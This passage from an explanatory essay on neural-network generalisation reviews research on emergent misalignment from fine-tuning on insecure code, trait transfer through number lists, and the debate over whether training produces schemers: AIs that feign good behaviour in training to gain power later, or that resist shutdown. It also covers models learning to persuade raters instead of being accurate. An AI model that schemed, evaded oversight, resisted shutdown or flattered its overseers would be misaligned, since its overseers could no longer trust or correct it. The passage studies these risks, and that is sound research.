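The ResNet-50 copies are a better test because each started from its own random weights. On ObjectNet, two copies gave the same answer for 49.1% of pictures, but each was right on about 25.9%. Both were right on at most 25.9% of pictures, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%. Both were wrong on at most 74.1%, so when both were wrong, they gave the same answer at least 31% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, two wrong copies would give the same answer about 1% of the time.

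Wrong answers are never spread evenly across categories, since a mug looks more like a bowl than like a bicycle. But the networks learned that similarity from the pictures. The copies disagreed much more often on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, though they still agreed far more often than chance.

Errors also overlap between language models from different developers. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had strongly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Such comparisons cannot distinguish the effect of a common inductive bias from that of overlapping training data.

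Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A vote among several models can remove errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that come from a bias they all share. Shah and colleagues found that groups of independently trained networks still ignored every complex feature. A vote among McCoy and colleagues' 100 models would be wrong on almost every passive sentence designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut.

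## Fine-tuned language models: what a narrow set of examples teaches

Developers who need a language model for a new task usually fine-tune an existing one, often on only a few thousand examples. The pretrained weights act as an inductive bias because they make some changes in behaviour easy to learn and others hard.

### How inherited weights guide later training

The tiny network from the discussion of kernels shows how this works. Its input features are u and v, and its output is a_1 b_1 u + a_2 b_2 v. Gradient descent changes the coefficient of u at a rate proportional to a_1² + b_1², and the coefficient of v at a rate proportional to a_2² + b_2². Suppose pretraining has left a_1 = b_1 = 1 and a_2 = b_2 = 0.01. If u and v have the same value in every fine-tuning example, the coefficient of u moves 2 / 0.0002 = 10,000 times as fast as the coefficient of v. The network therefore fits the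 new labels almost entirely through u, the feature it already used.

Theorists call such models *diagonal linear networks*. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, work out what fine-tuning does to a network of this kind with d features. They take the limit in which the two weights behind each coefficient start out equal in size, so features that pretraining did not use start with weights near zero. Many sets of coefficients β may fit the new data perfectly. Gradient descent ends at the set with the lowest cost, which in this limit is

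cost = (sum of |β_j| over features the pretrained model did not use) + (sum of |β_i| − sign_i × β_i over features it did use),

where sign_i is +1 or −1, the sign of the pretrained coefficient. An inherited feature that keeps its sign costs nothing, however much its coefficient grows or shrinks. A new feature with a coefficient of 3 costs 3. An inherited feature that changes from a positive coefficient to −3 costs 6, so the network would sooner pick up a new feature that does the same job.

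The bias reduces the number of examples a new task requires. Let s be the number of features that matter for the task, m the number of those that the pretrained model lacks or has with the wrong sign, and f the number of inherited features that are irrelevant. When the labels contain no noise, fine-tuning finds the right coefficients with high probability from a number of examples proportional to about

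s + f + m ln(d).

If 20 of a million possible features matter, a network trained from scratch has m = 20, and the formula gives 20 + 20 × 13.8 = 296. If pretraining has already supplied 18 of the 20 with the right signs, m = 2 and the formula gives 20 + 2 × 13.8, or about 48.

The same bias also preserves mistakes, because it does not penalize inherited features even when they are irrelevant. Only the data can push their coefficients to zero. With noisy labels, Declèves and colleagues can guarantee that stopping training at the right time keeps out new irrelevant features, but not that it removes inherited ones. Their theorems assume independent Gaussian inputs and a linear output, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not predict what a language model will do.

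### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect of fine-tuning, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. No comment in the answers acknowledges the flaws, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), which reused the data. Betley and colleagues then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some of the answers were misogynistic, and some expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

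To measure the effect, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. About 20% of answers from GPT-4o were misaligned, and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, 4.7% of coherent answers were misaligned.

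Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a lesson. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment. In the original data, the user asks for working code and gets a hidden vulnerability, which is how a careless or malicious programmer would behave, whereas a helpful teacher would give the same code to a user who wanted it for a lesson.

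Other groups have reproduced the effect. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the procedure on the same Qwen model and found 6.6% of coherent answers misaligned (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, induced it in a 14-billion-parameter model with risky financial advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted ones did so to a lesser degree. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken earlier safety training whatever the examples contain.

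These percentages do not measure how often users of a deployed model would see such answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on 1,414 questions of the kind people commonly ask, and the original questions nearly always drew the most misaligned answers. Rao's team found that fine-tuning had no strong effect on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, even though the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

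### Why the broad change is easier to learn

At least two changes in behaviour would fit the insecure-code data. The model could learn to write flawed code and otherwise stay the same, or it could become a bad assistant in general. Which change is smaller depends on what the model has already learned. Pretraining text contains many malicious and careless characters, so a model may need only a slight adjustment to imitate one. It also has to learn when not to imitate that character if it is to be malicious only in code.

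In 2026 Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions directly and, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, found the general one much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang's team fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but gave clearly more aligned answers elsewhere. The few apparent cases shrank as the team graded more answers. Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment on other questions grew as the training loss on the narrow data fell.

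The models' internal activity gives more evidence that the broad solution builds on something already present. Drake and Eberstadt averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference as a "persona" direction. They could detect this direction in the base model, before any training to follow instructions. Adding it to the activations of a different model that shared only pretraining with the first made 2.8% of that model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so the direction influences the behaviour but does not account for all of it.

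Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that pretraining affects how a model behaves after narrow fine-tuning. They used the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answer would be afterwards, and could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions. The rest presumably depends on the fine-tuning data and on chance. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on the same data can still differ considerably, as McCoy's hundred copies of BERT did.

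### When the change stays narrow

Fine-tuning on insecure code does not always make a model broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code both with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, and with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Of all answers from the instruction-trained model, 3.4% were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The lower rate was no different from that of models trained on secure code, and it stayed that low in four separate runs.

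An adapter's *rank* limits how many independent directions of change it can make in each table of weights. At rank 1, 10.4% of answers were misaligned. At rank 64, 1.3% were, while the share of insecure code rose, somewhat unevenly, from 1.4% to 5.4%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for flawed code and uses the existing persona instead, while a larger one can learn just the narrow task. This interpretation has limits, since 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed little broad misalignment at any rank.

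When the researchers used a prompt that made a fully fine-tuned coding model answer mostly in prose, at most 1.8% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned. This test matters because the fully fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions with code, which cannot express much malice and so could have hidden misalignment.

The size of the change in the weights doesn't explain the difference either. If training favoured the broad solution because it needs a smaller change, then penalising large changes should make full fine-tuning more likely to produce it. Drake and Eberstadt tried increasingly strong penalties. The strongest eliminated the model's tendency to write insecure code, but misaligned answers never rose above about 1%. They ran the test only once per setting, and it doesn't rule out that the broad solution is more efficient in some other sense.

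Full fine-tuning does not always prevent broad misalignment. The same model, fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. The rate is also hard to predict from how openly harmful the training data is. Extreme sports advice was independently rated the most openly harmful of four datasets, but it produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, compared with 13.9% for risky financial advice and 21.7% for bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt also cite Wang and colleagues, who fully fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Incorrect code led to broad misalignment once it made up about 75% of the data, while about 25% was enough for incorrect health advice. Full fine-tuning on insecure code can therefore cause broad misalignment in one model but not in another.

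Trying to block the broad solution can increase misalignment. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activations away from the persona direction while training on bad medical advice. This raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%, and it did so in all three runs. Their explanation is that training compensated for the push by strengthening the persona.

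The evidence that emergent misalignment can be reversed quickly has also not held up. Rao's team first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a model, and that the model then resisted further bad advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again when they returned to the bad advice. They also failed to reproduce a sudden shift in the adapter's weights that an earlier study had linked to the onset of misalignment, so the evidence that this shift is a reliable warning sign did not hold up either. Despite the title of their paper, they did reproduce emergent misalignment itself.

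### Harmless examples and a change of prompt

A narrow dataset can have broad effects even when its examples are harmless. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became more misaligned on unrelated questions, while popular tastes had no such effect. In late 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues described "weird generalization". In one of their examples, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) mention in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a model that learned bird names from an earlier century sometimes answered as if it belonged to that century.

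The bird names are a clear example of training data that fit more than one rule. A model could predict every training answer by learning to use old names only for birds, or by learning to write like a person of that time. A model trained on a great deal of old writing can already imitate such a person, so the broader rule may be easier to adopt.

Tan and colleagues found a simple way to influence this choice, which they call *inoculation prompting*. Before fine-tuning, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, and they then test the trained model without the instruction. In one experiment, every training answer solved a school mathematics problem in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers alone used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversations. They also trained models on the same answers with an instruction added. When the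 instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals, it learned to answer in Spanish without them.

This probably happens because the instruction makes the trait unsurprising. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. If the only choices are Spanish and English, the error signal is one minus the probability of the answer in the training data, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Training then pushes the model much less toward speaking Spanish in general. In a further test, Tan's team first taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

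The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on their task, and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar instruction that did not mention flawed code did not have this effect. Drake and Eberstadt confirmed the method on insecure code, where it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. Inoculation also explains the result of the original educational control, because a request for flawed code accounts for the flaws just as an inoculation prompt does.

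The method suppresses a trait without fully removing it. Some prompts could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models, including "You write insecure code", which does not ask for general malice. Businesses that build on a language model often write their own instructions for it, so a test with the default prompt can miss behaviour that appears with another.

### Traits that pass through numbers

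In all these cases, a person reading the training data could guess which trait might spread. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data gives no such clue. For example, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

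Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small step Δ_T. The student now learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let J be the table of rates at which those outputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. With squared error, one gradient step of size η moves the student's weights by

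Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T,

and therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

So whatever the inputs are, the student's first step never goes against the teacher's direction, and it goes partly in that direction unless the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for those inputs. If the teacher's step lowered some loss, such as one that rewards a love of cats, the student's step will tend to lower that loss too.

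A model with two weights, both starting at zero, illustrates this. Its number output is θ_1 + θ_2, and its liking for cats is θ_1. Training the teacher to like cats moves its θ_1 to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. The student is trained only to match this number output, and gradient descent divides the change equally between its two weights, 0.05 each. The student therefore acquires half of the teacher's liking for cats. If the student were built differently, so that its liking for cats was −θ_1, the same training would have produced a slight dislike.

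The argument needs a shared starting point because it uses one table J for both models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a kernel version that relies on the same assumption. The theorem also covers only the student's first step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, and gives no guarantee for the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked the later steps in a small network for handwritten digits, where the student copied only outputs that did not stand for any digit. The pull towards the teacher's trait stayed weak but positive throughout training, and it contributed to the transfer.

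Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which fits the theorem. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report such transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained thousands of students under many settings, mostly using 160-million-parameter Pythia models, and counted a run as successful when the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives the share of successful runs and the median gain among them, in percentage points of probability.

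| Relation between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these success rates are well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, at least in small models. But a shared starting point makes the effect much larger and more reliable.

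How the trait passes from teacher to student seems to depend on the model. Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher produces each number. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The random lists still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. Earlier studies of instruction-trained models had found that changes such as shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) took this as a sign that the teacher's outputs encode the trait much as a random network would.

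Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning also failed to pass on the trait in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and that plain gradient descent failed too, even though it reached a loss about as low as the Adam optimiser did. But Tang's team produced the effect in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent after raising the learning rate. A failure under one set of training choices is therefore weak evidence that the effect cannot occur under others.

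Even when the trait passes to the student, it can mostly disappear if the prompt changes. Nief's team trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers when training and testing used the same opening instruction, up from 9% before training. When the test had no opening instruction, the figure was 13%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related preferences often increased in students as well, sometimes more than the teacher's own preference.

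The experiments most relevant to deployed systems concern distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another. Tang and colleagues tested a form in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Although they screened the text for the teacher's preferred animal, the preference passed to the student more consistently and with less training than through number lists. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. When they also removed animal names from the probabilities, the effect became much weaker, but it persisted between copies of the same model. Filtering the visible text therefore does not reliably keep a teacher's traits out of its student. But the traits in these tests were implanted preferences for animals, trees and colours, so the tests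 do not show how often harmful traits pass between the models that companies release.

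## Whether a perfect fit implies correct behaviour elsewhere: the arguments

A model can pass every test its developers run and still have a trait that appears only on other inputs. The rarer those inputs were in the data the test was drawn from, the less a good test result guarantees about them.

### From one set of inputs to another

Let P(x) be the frequency of input x in the source of the training and test data, and Q(x) its frequency in use. Let e(x) be 1 if the model is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. Suppose that no input becomes more than C times as frequent, so that Q(x) ≤ C × P(x) for every x. Then

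new error = sum of Q(x) e(x) ≤ C × (sum of P(x) e(x)) = C × old error.

If the old error is 0.1% and C = 10, the new error is at most 1%. It reaches 1% only if every input the model gets wrong becomes ten times as frequent.

The old error is an average over everything the source could produce, so a perfect fit to a finite training set does not make it zero. Developers have to estimate it from held-out examples. A model with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting all of 3,000 random held-out examples right. A perfect score on them therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error is below about 0.1%.

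That is not much help with rare inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a certain phrase, which occurs in one input in a million. A test with 3,000 examples will almost certainly miss it. If the phrase turns up in one input in 100 after release, C is 10,000 and the true error rises from 0.0001% to 1%. But developers who know only that the old error is below 0.1% get a limit of 10,000 × 0.1% = 1,000%, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

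For inputs that never occur in the original source, P(x) is zero, so no finite C exists and no bound follows. The model could be wrong on all of them. If such inputs make up a share q of the new data, and the others become at most C times as frequent, the new error is at most C × old error + q. With the numbers above and q = 5%, the limit is 6%. Lowering the limit below 5% would require an assumption about how the model treats unfamiliar inputs, that is, about its inductive bias.

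### The odds between functions that fit

Bayes' rule shows how such an assumption enters. The posterior odds between two functions are their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. Two functions that fit every label perfectly both assign the labels a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Suppose developers want one particular function, which has a prior probability of 2^−100. Another 2^20 functions, about a million, fit the data equally well but behave in unwanted ways on other inputs, and each has a prior probability of 2^−110. Each unwanted function is 1,024 times less likely than the wanted one, but together they have a probability of 2^20 × 2^−110 = 2^−90, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 against the wanted function. If each unwanted function had a probability of 2^−125 instead, the odds would be 32 to 1 in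 favour of the wanted one. The odds therefore depend on both the number of unwanted functions and their prior probabilities. Samples of untrained networks show that the prior probabilities of different functions can differ enormously.

New examples, however many, change these odds only if the functions disagree about them. An example halves the total probability of the remaining unwanted functions if half of them get it wrong. Ten such examples make the odds even, and ten more make them 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wanted function.

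Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider regions of a network's weights instead of exact functions, and allow the fit to be imperfect. They compare a simple solution u that is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not intend, with a complex solution v that is aligned. For a large number n of examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is roughly

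n × (loss of v − loss of u) + (λ_v − λ_u) × ln(n).

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures a solution's complexity. It is low for a solution in a broad basin, where many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. Suppose v fits better than the simple solution, with a loss lower by 0.01 per example, but its λ is higher by 10. The simple solution is still more probable until n, the number of training examples, reaches about 9,100.

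If both solutions fit equally well, the first term disappears and the preference for the simple one grows as data accumulate. This happens because the region of weights around each solution also contains weights that only almost fit, and additional data rule these out faster around the complex solution. The odds between the two exact functions alone would stay fixed. The formula comes from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, and describes an ideal Bayesian learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent need not end at the most probable weights. Their misaligned solution is also hypothetical, so the formula shows how a simple, unwanted solution could be favoured, but not that real training data produce one.

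### Counting possible goals

The best-known attempt to predict an AI's goals in this way concerns deception. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to help itself or other AIs gain power later. Carlsmith calls such an AI a *schemer*. It would have to understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that training with standard methods on long, realistic tasks would produce a schemer, if the AI is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals and understands its situation.

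Carlsmith illustrates the counting argument with a model that earns rewards for collecting gold coins. To do well, a model that is not a schemer has to want gold coins, something that nearly always coincides with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins until training is over. Far more goals therefore lead to well-behaved schemers than to well-behaved models of other kinds. On this argument, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

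More training examples would not rule out schemers the way they rule out ordinary wrong rules. The rule "go right" fails as soon as the coin in CoinRun moves, but a schemer would fetch the coin from anywhere while it believed it was in training. By this reasoning, a schemer fits all the data it recognises as training data, so only the prior odds count against it.

Carlsmith argues that schemer-like goals being more numerous does not by itself make them more probable. He compares that inference to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent could rule out half of the possible goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. The example assumes that the steps push against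 scheming, which is the point in dispute.

Carlsmith relies instead on the "hazy" counting argument. He reasons that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids it. He describes this argument as unprincipled and informal, but says that a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers rests on some version of a counting argument.

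Scheming must also be worthwhile for the model, and Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that it would be. Training might keep changing the model's goals even while it plays along, which would defeat the purpose of scheming. The extra reasoning that scheming requires could lower the model's performance. And before a model understands that it is in training, a goal such as making paperclips only lowers its reward. The term *scheming* combines several claims, which *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) lists separately: that an AI's goals differ from those of people, that it tends to pursue them autonomously, and that it knows about the difference and hides it. Counting possible goals can support only the first of these.

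### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

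They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples perfectly. If training picked one at random, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. But networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems, even though the deliberately "poisoned" networks show that they can also represent functions that generalise badly.

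Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They mention an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that a cube's sides are at most 50 centimetres is a half if all lengths are equally likely, but an eighth if all volumes are. The same problem arises with Carlsmith's four broad types of model that could earn high reward, one of which is schemers. Treating the types as equally likely gives schemers a probability of 25%, while treating every goal as equally likely makes schemers almost certain.

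They also doubt that an AI has a separate component for storing a goal, which could hold a goal about paperclips as easily as one about gold coins. They think a network learns many context-dependent habits, and people may then describe its overall behaviour as pursuing a goal. Carlsmith answers that people do act on explicit goals, as when someone books a flight because they want to go to New York. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in this looser sense.

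The overfitting example refutes the inference from the number of possible schemers to their probability, but it does not show that schemers are improbable. Belrose and Pope need evidence that training disfavours scheming to support their conclusion that the chance of it arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle sign that it could escape. This bias is real, but it is weaker evidence against scheming in language models, because one sentence in the prompt can change their behaviour completely. In the inoculation experiments, for instance, a model could learn to answer in Spanish with an instruction and in English without it.

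Carlsmith also defends his weaker version. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know his tastes, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate at a Chinese restaurant. Now suppose we learn that Bob recently went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. We would have guessed wrong about his leisure by counting, but it is not clear that this should change our minds about the restaurant. Carlsmith similarly thinks that someone who knew nothing about neural networks would have been right to take overfitting seriously.

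The analogy is imperfect because Bob's taste in food may have nothing to do with golf, whereas one training process determines both how a network generalises and what goals it acquires. Success at generalising should therefore be some evidence about the network's goals. The strength of that evidence depends on which property training favours and whether schemers lack it, a question Carlsmith puts to his critics. If training favours simple functions, schemers might be simple too. If it favours models that behave consistently, a schemer is arguably consistent, since it pursues one goal throughout.

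One reader of the essay objected that networks avoid overfitting today because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent it. This is partly true, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the standard networks that Zhang and colleagues trained generalised even without regularisation, and random weights already favour simple functions. More importantly, researchers could discard the methods that caused overfitting because testing a model on held-out data reveals it. A successful schemer would do well on the same test, so trial and error would not remove it unless researchers had some other way to detect it.

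### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who has made counting arguments himself, accepts that counting functions is a mistake. He argues for counting the programs, or settings of a network's weights, that implement each function. Overfitting is then no longer the expected result.

If a program is held in a memory of 1,000 bits and a simple rule that fits the data takes 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 settings of the memory implement the rule. If a program that stores all the training answers in a table needs 600 bits, the other 400 determine what it does on new inputs, so there are 2^400 settings for all such programs together. These programs compute a huge number of different functions, but a random memory is 2^500 times as likely to hold the simple rule as all of them combined. Untrained networks behave roughly this way, since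 a few simple functions come up again and again.

In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, applies this to goals. A program that says "the goal is" and then reads whatever happens to be in the memory is shorter than one that names a particular goal. Suppose that naming the wanted goal takes 50 bits. A schemer can leave those 50 bits free, but it needs k extra bits for the machinery of scheming, such as working out when it is safe to misbehave. For every setting that gives the wanted model there are then

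2^(50 − k)

settings that give a schemer. If k = 30, schemers are about a million times as numerous. If k = 70, they are about a million times as rare.

Nobody has measured either number in a real network, and both may be smaller than they look. Carlsmith notes that any advanced model will need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a well-behaved model only has to point to one of them. That might take ten bits instead of 50. Replying to a related objection, Byrnes argues that a powerful AI will already be able to plan and deceive, so scheming needs little additional machinery. Carlsmith's own guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He is thinking partly of speed, which a count of bits leaves out. A schemer has to keep track of both what is true and what it should pretend, and this takes time on every task.

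Hubinger says he has no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks. Belrose objects that Hubinger's calculations use an idealised prior over programs, like the one in Solomonoff induction, and that this prior may have little to do with gradient descent. Alex Turner, who has also published on this style of argument, agrees that one would have to estimate how much of the weight space leads to scheming, but points out that nobody can yet do this for future models and tasks.

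Turner argues that counting gives practically no evidence that pretraining and light training on human feedback will make a model a schemer. He explicitly excludes systems that developers train to pursue goals autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is about models with goals, trained on long real-world tasks, so the two disagree less than the exchange suggests. Turner also warns against assuming that a trained model wants reward. In the usual algorithms, the reward determines how strongly each example changes the weights, and the model may or may not come to care about it.

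More recent work has not settled the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that several goals can fit the training rewards and that inductive biases determine which one generalises. It rates the chance that this leads to harmful long-term goals as anything "from very unlikely to plausible", depending on those biases and on how developers use the system.

### Rearranging the rewards

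Turner and colleagues published a more formal counting argument in 2021, about whether AIs would resist being switched off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains and criticises it. The theorems concern an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. If one choice leaves open all the futures that another does and more, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

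In a simplified version, an agent has to settle permanently in one of six states, each with a different reward, and in one of these states the agent is switched off. Being switched off is the best choice in only one sixth of the ways to assign the six rewards to the states, so in this sense "most" reward functions favour staying on.

Thorstad replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", which the agent can move around in freely but can never leave. Each state in Dreamland is a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 95 states and five states lie outside it, 95% of the arrangements make some part of Dreamland the best choice. By this reasoning, developers could make an AI harmless by adding enough kinds of sheep-counting. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all those activities about equally, but then the number of states does not determine what the agent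 will do, and the original argument fails for the same reason. As with the cube factory, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

He also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them, and knowing whether it could again requires knowing the prior. Even if power would help an agent with many of its goals, it does not follow that the agent would do whatever it takes to get it. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if sure to get away with it, because they care about other things too.

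Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds, but a schemer would give the same answer. Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model start giving harmful answers, so good answers in one conversation do not show how the model will behave after further training.

### When the labels are wrong

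In the arguments so far, the wanted function fits all the training data. If some labels are wrong, it does not, because it gives the correct answer where those labels are wrong. A learner that must fit the data perfectly then cannot choose the wanted function, however high its prior probability.

Random mistakes are fairly harmless when there are many examples. If each rater is independently wrong 10% of the time, most labels for a common type of question will still be right. A model may memorise the exceptions, but they follow no pattern that it could apply to new questions. When mistakes are systematic, for example because raters usually believe answers that sound confident, a model can predict the raters' judgements better by learning that pattern than by learning the truth.

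A learner that allows for some mistakes still counts each systematic mistake as evidence against the truthful function, though it does not reject that function outright. Suppose the learner assumes that any yes-or-no label has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the raters make 20 systematic mistakes in 10,000 labels. The truthful function gives each wrong label a probability of 0.01, while a function that predicts the raters gives it 0.99. Each mistake therefore shifts the odds against the truthful function by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits, and 20 mistakes shift them by 133 bits. The truthful function stays ahead only if its prior probability was more than 2^133 times as high. Collecting more data from the same raters makes the problem worse, because with ten times as many labels the truthful function would need an advantage of about 1,326 bits.

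The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes some evidence of this in practice. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to their human raters, but their answers were no more accurate. The raters meant to reward correct answers, but they rewarded answers that seemed correct to them.

### Two ways to answer a question

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a difficult form of this problem in a report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to tell people what it has learned. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might represent the theft internally, because this helps it predict later footage, while a person watching the screen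 notices nothing.

The developers add a component called a *reporter*, which reads the AI's internal representation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on answers from people who have watched the footage. At least two functions could fit those answers. The *direct translator* puts what the AI represents about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree whenever the people are right. When the thief's picture fools the people, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

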